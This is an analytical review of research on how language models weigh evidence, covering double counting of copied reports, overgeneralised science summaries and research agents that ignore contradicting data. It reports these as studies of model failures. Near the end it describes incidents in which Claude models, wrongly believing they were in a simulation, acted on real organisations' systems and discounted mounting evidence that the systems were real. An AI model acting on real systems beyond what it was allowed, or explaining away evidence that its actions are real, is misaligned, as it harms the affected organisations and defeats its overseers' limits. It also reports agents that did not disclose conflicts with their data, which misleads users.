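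The claim that models use data accurately holds best when a problem supplies every number. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models received the contents of the urns and the prior, and combined the evidence correctly to within rounding in nine of ten configurations. Filbry and colleagues found nearly exact updating in ProteinWorld when models could reason. But models that answered without reasoning failed the same problems, even though the data were intact. Huang and colleagues likewise found that triggers such as an irrelevant number shifted the judgements of three models by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The theory doesn't explain these processing errors.

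The currency experiment fits well with the theory that models are blind to the data's origin. The models' answers reflected which sum people had chosen, but not that they had chosen it because it was larger. The low scores on unhinted questions in CausalPitfalls also fit. However, a model that can explain a selection problem after a hint has the relevant knowledge but doesn't routinely check for such problems. Haiku's modest success with distorted coefficients is also evidence against complete blindness.

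In Fiedler's account, myopia does not come from limited capacity or shallow thought, so extra reasoning should not correct it. The CausalPitfalls results give some reason to doubt this for language models. The reasoning model o4-mini scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.1 on the two paradoxes when both worked from the raw data. But the models also differ in other ways, so a clean comparison would switch reasoning on and off in the same model, as Filbry and colleagues did to study updating.

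The evidence on the exploratory symptoms is more limited. CausalPitfalls partly tests the confusion of levels of aggregation, because it includes Simpson's paradox, but its main results don't separate Simpson's paradox from Berkson's. In the Dutch grants example, some models made the opposite mistake and looked to subgroups for an explanation that wasn't there. The experiment with 43 or 10,583 people found that the larger number made no difference. This doesn't test the lure of popularity, which is about unequal sample sizes in the sense that models give too much weight to whatever has the most text.

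This mismatch affects most of the comparison. Scholten and colleagues mainly discuss the training text as a biased sample of the world, while the experiments put a small sample in the prompt. A model might learn a slanted view from its training and still readily criticize a survey that a user shows it.

A direct test of that second ability would keep the data the same and change only the stated method of collection. The earlier customer survey had 60 favourable replies and 120 unfavourable ones. If the company drew 180 customers at random and all of them replied, the best estimate of satisfaction is 33%, but if dissatisfied customers were three times as likely to reply as satisfied ones, it is 60%. A model that calculates well but ignores the data's origin would answer 33% in both cases. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. The test would also need a third version,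 which says only that customers replied through a link on the complaints page. That version has no exact answer, but a model with good sampling judgement should give a wider range and explain that the true figure is probably above 33%.

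## Whether copies of one source are counted as several

A sample can also mislead by containing the same observation several times. If ten newspapers print one agency's story, a reader who collects all ten has only one observation. The usual formulas for sampling error assume independent draws, so someone who counts the reprints as ten observations will be overconfident.

Reports can also be partly dependent. If errors follow a bell curve and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

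k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, ten reports are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of reports can be worth more than 3.3. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) uses simulations based on this kind of model to show that counting reports instead of their original sources can cause large calibration errors. A simulation can't show whether language models make the mistake. Scholten and colleagues expected them to, since susceptibility to repetition is one of their symptoms of metacognitive myopia, and people often make it too.

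### Reprints in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, first measured how common copying is. They drew 200,000 English news articles at random from an archive covering 2017 to 2019 and searched for pairs from different outlets with nearly the same text. Of these articles, 18.9% had a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many of the near-copies.

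They also labelled 150 of the matched pairs. Of these, 52 were agency stories, 40 were articles shared among papers with one owner, 22 were syndicated pieces, 8 were press releases and one was an article republished by an aggregator. The other 27 matched only because of standard text such as login pages, but removing such text left the overall figure at 18.9%.

In the main experiment, four models judged whether claims were true. To keep the models from relying on memory, the researchers used 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. Some versions included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

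| False claims accepted | One report | Three identical reports | Ten identical reports | Three identical reports with note | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since nothing in the prompt distinguished true claims from false ones. Accepting a claim was therefore not in itself a mistake, because one report may be enough reason to believe where someone was born. The evidence of double counting is the rise in acceptance from one report to three identical ones. The rise was large for Llama and phi4. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it could be chance, because 22 claims switched to accepted and 12 switched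 the other way. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report.

Acceptance rates can exaggerate a change in belief. If a model gives many claims a probability just below its threshold for answering "true", a small increase will make it accept all of them. With an "unsure" option added, phi4 still went from accepting 33% of the claims to 96%. But neither version of the test measured how far the probabilities moved.

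The number of outlets affected acceptance, as did the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, because it accepted 93% when the three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports.

The note should have brought acceptance back to about the level for one report. It had no significant effect on Llama or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, although it had accepted 64% after a single report. It also rejected the true claims about invented people, so the note apparently acted as a warning about the story. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

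Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, and the Gemini 2.5 models are several releases old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. They do show that telling a model about copying may not lead it to adjust for the copying.

Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies before the model saw them. In one test, they inserted claims into real articles, grouped the near-copies, and showed phi4 one report per group. It then accepted 9% of the copied lies, compared with 57% when it saw every report. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the same detector had found those groups of copies in the first place.

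A detector that compares text found none of the 600 rewrites that three language models made of 200 articles. A second detector, which checks whether a later article adds new names and figures, caught most rewrites by phi4 and reduced phi4's acceptance of reworded lies from 67% to 14%. However, it recognised only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists who rework an agency story usually add their own details.

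It is also unsafe to accept any claim that seems to have two sources. A detector that recognises 92% of lightly edited copies will miss at least one of ten copies 57% of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and a missed copy looks like a second source. Wrong groupings also affect models directly. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the content of the records fixed and changed only how they were grouped. Falsely splitting records into more groups shifted the results by 10 to 33 percentage points, and falsely merging them shifted the results 9 to 32 points the other way.

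### The value of a second and third report

A reprint adds nothing, but two reports that share a source may each contain some information of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built problems of this kind with exact answers. Each problem has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and two sources. Each source has a reading of the state, which is right with probability a, and issues three reports of that reading. Each report has a probability e of stating the opposite of the reading. A report is right if the reading is right and the report keeps it, or if both go wrong, so its reliability is

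r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The researchers kept r at 0.65 in the main problems and varied where the errors came from. At one extreme, the source is always right and errors enter each report independently, as when three people mishear a reliable announcer. At the other, the source is right only 65% of the time and all three reports repeat it exactly. The correlation between two reports being right, δ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

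At δ = 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. Suppose all three reports from one source say 1. The probability of this is

a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ = 0.387 if the state is 1

(1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ = 0.135 if the state is 0

The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87, compared with 1.86 for one report and 6.41 for three independent ones. Dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 gives 1.70, so the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent reports.

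| δ | Source right (a) | Report flipped (e) | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three agreeing reports are worth | Posterior from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

The third report adds less than the second because agreeing reports can only confirm what the source's reading was. At δ = 0.3, a thousand agreeing reports would leave no doubt about the reading, but the reading is right only 74.9% of the time, so the posterior can't go higher than that. Three agreeing reports already bring it to 74%. If one of the three disagrees, it cancels one of the other two, and together they give exactly as much evidence as a single report.

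### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version that told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as 65% reliable. This is exactly right when the later reports are copies, but it discards the evidence in four of the six observations when the reports err independently.

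Suppose the prior is 50%, one source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 0, 1 and 1 in that order. Five reports favour 1 and one favours 0. If their errors were independent, the odds for 1 would be 1.86⁴, or about 11.9, giving a posterior of 92%. Under the instruction, only the first report from each source counts. Those are 1 and 0, so the answer is 50%.

The table gives the expected Brier score of several methods (lower is better). These scores follow from the design and don't depend on any language model.

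| Method | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.133 | 0.154 | 0.166 | 0.178 |
| Count every report as independent | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| Count the earliest report from each source | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Count the majority view of each source once | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 0.178 |

Counting only the earliest report from each source always scores 0.178, because this method uses two equally reliable reports and ignores any information in the others. Taking each source's majority view also counts each source once, but loses much less information. At δ = 0.3, even counting every report as independent does better than using only the earliest reports.

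Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact posterior on 743 and 744, respectively, of the 744 problems with independent errors. With it, both gave the rule's answer on all 744, and their expected Brier scores worsened from about 0.133 to 0.177 because they followed the instruction and replaced a correct calculation with one that ignored most of the evidence. At δ = 1 the instruction did not reduce their accuracy, because the rule and the exact posterior agree.

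Claude Haiku 5.5 did overcount. It treated three agreeing reports as 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 independent ones at the four levels of dependence. The instruction therefore improved its score by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but worsened it by about the same amount when they erred independently.

GPT-6 Luna had a different problem in that it often just repeated the prior. At δ = 0 it gave the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 problems, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior anyway. The instruction still improved Luna's score by 0.014 by moving some answers away from the prior and towards the evidence. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, although the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least.

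Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note explaining that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount. The note never worsened the score of any of these four models by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence, but the average improvement was also small, at less than 0.002.

The near-perfect results come from prompts that disclosed the prior, a, e, r and δ and labelled the source of every report, so the models had a fully specified calculation, as in ProteinWorld. In a later run, the researchers described the dependence in words and withheld a, e and δ. Opus and Sol then matched the exact posterior in 319 and 435 of 998 problems, instead of in all of them. They could hardly have matched it every time without the numbers. Their errors were also not necessarily large. At δ = 0.3, for example,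 Opus treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones instead of 1.70.

Opus and Sol also reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. When the researchers told it to give only the probability in another run, its exact matches fell from 375 to 75 of 998. Writing out the calculation also made a large difference in the coin and protein experiments.

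### Two papers from one clinical trial

Reviewers of medical research aren't told how correlated two papers are, so they first have to notice that the papers are correlated at all. A clinical trial often leads to several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of particular outcomes. If the treatment group happened to be healthier from the start, this could affect the results in every paper from the trial. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore treats the study as the unit of interest and has reviewers link all reports of the same study.

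*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same. One claim used in the test was that the drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The model first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The additional evidence was either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

In one set of sessions, GPT-5.5 had to pick the independent paper from the two, and it chose correctly in all ten calls for each of three medical topics. In separate sessions, it assessed the claim after one paper had been added and marked whether that paper was independent corroboration. When the added paper came from the original trial, GPT-5.5 wrongly marked it as independent in all 15 calls, five per topic.

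In 45 control calls that either repeated the original evidence verbatim or added nothing, GPT-5.5 never counted this as new support. The error arose when the same patients appeared under a new title with new results, so a test using only exact copies would have missed it.

Telling GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by study removed the error. On two further topics, its mistakes fell from four of five calls to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. The same instruction did not help Qwen3-4B or Gemma 3 4B, which were wrong in all five calls on both topics.

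The study is small. It covers three topics, so repeated calls show consistency within those topics but little about medical papers in general. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, because asking which of two papers is independent makes it clear that independence matters, whereas the assessment covered many other things. The main measure was a yes-or-no mark, so the results don't show how overconfident the model became. A second STRIVE paper can also add information about migraine, even though it doesn't report a second trial.

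### Claimed provenance and order

GPT-5.5 could check trial names and registration numbers, but often a model has only a claim about where a piece of evidence came from. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how such claims affect what models do with a proposed answer. In one example the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator gives 137 instead of the correct 127. They isolated the effect of the answer's stated source by changing nothing else.

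All nine models in the main arithmetic tests adopted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user. A user's answer was also more persuasive when introduced with "My calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. Giving a calculator more weight is reasonable, but anyone can type that a calculator produced a number. Kawada and Kellis point out that if either a tool or a user could have produced a text, the text alone can't prove which one did. Proving it requires an outside check, such as a cryptographic tag on genuine tool output. The same problem affects claims of independence, since ten copied reports could each be worded as a first-hand account.

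The order of messages also influenced the models, although the order of independent evidence should not matter. In Kawada and Kellis's formula, a model carries forward only part of its log-odds each time a new message arrives. Suppose it starts at 50%, one message multiplies the odds by 4 and another divides them by 4, so the two should cancel. If the model loses a quarter of its log-odds when the second message arrives, it ends at 59% if the favourable message came last and 41% if it came first. That loss is near the middle of the range implied by the order effects they measured, which were weaker than the formula predicted.

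When two different messages proposed the same answer, the second influenced the models less than it would have alone. Some discount may be justified, since a user who agrees with a calculator may have used it. The models largely ignored an exact repeat of a tool's message. In the news experiment, three identical reports strongly persuaded Llama 3.2 when they named three different outlets, but Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Both results would follow if models discount a speaker who repeats the same words but count the same words from several speakers as agreement.

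### Recognising dependence and using it

Models can also fail to use what they recognise in problems that don't involve copies. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of these solutions when asked only to check them, with room to write out their reasoning. But when asked to solve the same puzzles with a solution supplied, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected.

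This may be partly because the models rarely checked unless asked. On a further set of science problems, ten of the 12 models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens of working, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma 4 31B sometimes wrote much more, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the shortest third of its responses and 21% of the time in the longest third.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested whether models could identify which of two disagreeing sources had the better track record, and separately whether they used the track records when choosing between the sources. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records did not change its choices at all. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the same swap reversed every choice it made.

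Models varied almost as much in how they responded to dependence. Changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but those of GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B by less than one point. The models that barely shifted may still have taken dependence into account, because these choices had no single right answer. For example, a model that always sides with the source that has the better record could change its confidence without changing its choice. The later GPT-6.1 Sol weighed dependence almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues gave it the numbers and asked for a probability.

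Zhang and colleagues then gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for weighting sources. This increased the effect of track records on the models' choices by 39 and 47 percentage points, compared with giving them only an organised record of the evidence. Both models could already identify the better source, so the principle added a reason to use that knowledge.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew on one shared feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. They accepted rumours more than half the time under majority voting, and even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents can tell a repeated interpretation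 from new support.

Such records, like instructions to group papers by trial, make tracing sources an explicit part of the task. Training models on the provenance of reports is another possible approach. The clinical study and the one by Zhang and colleagues both asked about recognition and judgement in separate sessions, so neither tested whether a model uses its own answer about provenance. A model that did would still have to decide how much a related report adds. Discarding a second STRIVE paper because it doesn't report a new trial could repeat the mistake that made Opus and Sol less accurate.

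## Failures in summaries, research and agent work

Most of the tests so far gave the model a problem about evidence and asked for the answer. In ordinary work, the model has to judge evidence as part of another task, such as rewriting an abstract in plain words or analysing a dataset. The user doesn't mention that the answer depends on who was in the sample or on whether a new result contradicts an old belief. Researchers can still score such work by comparing a summary with its source, or by changing the data and checking whether the conclusion changes.

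### From a sample to everyone

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models' summaries extend trial results beyond the people in the trial. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

Two coders marked a text as generalised if its conclusions gave results in the present tense, recommended action, or included a generic, which is a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". A summary counted as overgeneralised if it had such a conclusion and the original did not. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and largely agreed.

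One trial in the sample tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide. Its abstract concluded that either of two weekly doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The conclusion also listed the other treatments they were on and noted no effect on body mass index. It takes three steps to turn this into a claim about everyone:

1. Drop the doses, the duration and the other treatments. The drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in the young people studied.
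2. Change the tense. The drug controls blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, including those unlike anyone in the trial.
3. Replace the comparison with a verdict. The drug is an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes.

Llama 3.3 70B took all three steps in one sentence. A doctor who reads only the last version can't tell that the evidence stops at 26 weeks, even though each step looks like a harmless edit. The model also added the word "safe", although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

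The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% did.

| Generalised conclusions | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
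| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |

Peters and Chin-Yee's headline finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the shares in the table minus the 20% for the abstracts, so they understate how often the models broadened a restricted conclusion. Only 80 abstracts had one. Llama broadened 73 of those 80 when told to avoid inaccuracies, and DeepSeek broadened 29 after a plain request.

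Six of the ten models generalised significantly more than the abstracts. None of the three Claude models did, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for this work. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only two, a split unlikely to arise by chance. The evidence that newer models do worse is also mixed. Claude 3.7 did worse than Claude 2, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both of the older OpenAI models.

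When the prompt asked for accuracy, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 1.90 times as high as with a plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. As a possible explanation, Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test it. They also tried only one wording. An instruction that named the problem, such as "use the past tense and say who was studied", might work better. Lowering the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of tokens, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

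### The human comparison and the coding

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as almost five times as likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

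The pooled figure also combines widely varying results. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Two thirds of the 600 article summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from Claude.

The psychologist and blogger Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects to using the original wording as the standard of comparison. The coders recorded whether a conclusion was broader than that wording, without judging whether the evidence justified the broader version. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious prose scientists write, and the same scientists generalise freely in their discussion sections. Readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so some of the counted errors may be ordinary inference.

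Some of the study's examples support this objection. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more of one type of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The coders counted this change of tense as an overgeneralisation, as they did much larger changes. A rate that combines small and large changes can't show how often a summary would mislead a reader.

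The objection explains less of the comparison with human experts, whose summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. Summarising therefore doesn't require broader claims, at least for an audience of doctors. Writers with other readers may be less careful. Utrecht University's press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study's coding measured how broad the conclusions were, not whether they were accurate.

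In the press release, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn the habit from scientific writing, and Peters adds that the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer ones that sound widely useful. Base models should already have the habit if it comes from scientific writing, and post-training should make it worse if raters favor it. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not do this.

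There is little evidence about newer models on the same task. Grawitch used the study's three prompts to test ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the study itself, and the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, this is an anecdote. It covers one article, which is about the mistake being tested.

### How people and models read generic claims

The harm done by a generic conclusion such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" depends on how readers interpret it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 18 conclusions had generic, past-tense and hedged versions. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely a conclusion applied (from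 "only to the people studied" to "all people") and how credible it was.

| Rating of generic claims, compared with lay people | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic may mean something narrower than the public understands, and the models read generics more broadly than either group. The past tense should limit a claim to the people studied. Relative to lay people's ratings of breadth, it lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point and raised the models' by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

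When asked for the best way to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the human majority, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because the wording was more confident and easier for non-experts to use. ChatGPT-5 is newer than any model in the summary study, so its preference is some evidence that the tendency persisted.

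Ratings are an indirect measure, however, because a model that rates most statements highly would look credulous here even if its summaries were careful. Fifty answers from one model are also not comparable to answers from fifty people.

### When the data contradict what the agent knows

A research agent can reach the right answer without using its data. Such an agent is a model that plans an analysis, writes and runs code, and interprets the output. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left", and got full marks.

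Each question had three versions of its data, one with the evidence intact, one with it removed and one with it reversed so that a different option was correct. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit had worked. The prompt was the same for every version. The main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, credits a correct answer on the intact data only if the agent also chooses the new correct option when the evidence is reversed and, when the evidence is removed, either changes its answer or reports that there isn't enough data to answer the question.

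| | Right with data | Right without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy but only 41% evidence-grounded accuracy. When the data was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. When the evidence was missing, they reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not answer the question.

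An agent can be right to keep the old answer. Suppose it is 99% sure from the literature that a gene marks a cell type, and the new data are ten times as likely if the gene does not. Bayes' rule lowers the odds from 99:1 to 9.9:1, which still leaves a probability of 91%. A biologist with one odd dataset might well suspect swapped labels. An agent with good reason to distrust its data should tell the user, but most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed the data only slightly more often (67%) when the reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

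Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was responsible by replacing the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, the Claude models' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but with data it barely changed. The models also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. The agents could therefore do the analysis, but familiar names had often kept them from basing their answers on it. The codes also removed other clues to meaning, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

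Each agent had to report whether the data supported its answer, and these reports contained some of the missing information. Agents claimed full support in only 13% of runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of runs that followed the new data. Kawada and Kellis found a similar pattern in logic puzzles, where models adopted solutions they had rejected when asked to check them.

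Part of the failure comes from the multiple-choice format, which made agents pick an answer even when they had no evidence. When the evidence was removed, adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit that Claude agents received for the original answer. The option did not reduce accuracy on intact data, but it did not help with reversed data, which did support an answer. Eighteen questions from one field are too few to estimate how often research agents in general ignore their results.

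### Counting ignored results in records of research

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study that uses a looser measure. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying dissolved metals by adding reagents or working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the written reasoning as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief.

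In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. The agent never updated a belief in 71% of them, and it revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%. Human experts who checked 25 of the runs agreed with almost 96% of the labels, so the labelling seems sound.

The percentages are shares of runs, so a run in which the agent used nineteen results and ignored one could count toward the 68%. Some runs may have contained no contradiction, so the 26% is not the share of contradictions that led to a revision. Ignored results were most common in routine tasks such as running a simulation (82%), where many intermediate results need no response, and least common where the agent had to test hypotheses (60%). Even 60% is high for tasks that consist of learning from results.

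A written record can also omit changes of mind. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a planning agent that moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never stated a belief and then revised it. The agent may have taken the evidence into account without writing this down, whereas Zhang and Li's reversed data test the conclusion itself. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reviews 64 submissions by nine agents working on open scientific problems. It lists accepting results despite contradictory evidence as a recurring fault but doesn't give a rate.

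### A case of discounted evidence

The most serious documented case comes from security testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models acted on real organisations' systems during exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of them, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, saw many signs of this and still concluded that their surroundings were simulated.

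Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same models. Mythos 5 classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the original run, it had described only 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the research model, which had investigated the matter at length, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% during that investigation.

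These gaps reflect more than bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies whether the evidence was real, but for the original models it counted only what they wrote unprompted. The original models also had good reason to expect a simulation because their instructions described one. But even a strong prior should weaken as evidence against it accumulates. If the chance of a real connection starts at one in 1,000, ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raise it to about 51%.

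The models could avoid the result of this calculation by supposing that someone had built a near-perfect copy of the internet. Every sign would then be about as likely in the simulation as outside it, so none would count as evidence. The research model adopted this explanation. But such a copy is very improbable, so the models should have given it a low prior instead of treating it as the default.

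Changes in Mythos 5's answers suggest more strongly that it failed to track evidence. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of answers. That share later fell close to zero, although signs of a real connection kept appearing. It jumped to about 40% after the system condensed the record a second time to save space. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although the question contained no new evidence.

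Anthropic also edited the record to add signs that the surroundings were real. At one decision point, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings might be real rose from about 11% to 88% as a result, but what the model did next did not change significantly. A test that scored only stated beliefs would not have shown that the behavior stayed much the same. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

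These incidents don't show how often models make such mistakes. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found seven runs with incidents of this severity, two of which involved a model mistakenly believing that the internet it was using was simulated. Most of the runs searched gave the model no opportunity to make that mistake, so dividing two by 481 million would be meaningless. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which a model saw similar evidence, including those in which it reached the right conclusion, and Anthropic does not report that number. Choosing runs to study because they ended badly also selects on the outcome.

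The cause also remains unclear. The replays show that particular edits changed the models' behaviour at particular moments, but they all start from the same few records. Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It suggests that models may tend to assume a task is simulated because many of their training tasks are. A later test used 12 scenarios built to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Several older models did worse than Mythos 5, so its score alone would not have marked it as unusual.

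## What models' internal states show about their confidence

Mythos 5 had no new evidence when it lowered its stated probability that its target was real, so stated probabilities can evidently change for other reasons. Some researchers compare a model's stated probability with the computation that produced it to find out what the probability depends on.

### The imitation argument

On the most sceptical view, the confidence a language model states depends only on how people write. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, point out that a model's reply to a question about its confidence is just more generated text. Training a model to predict text never compares words such as "I'm certain" or "about 70%" with the model's record of right and wrong answers. A larger model would therefore imitate human confidence more accurately,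 but its stated confidence would not match its accuracy any better. Calibration would have to come from outside the model, for example from a formula fitted to answers marked right or wrong.

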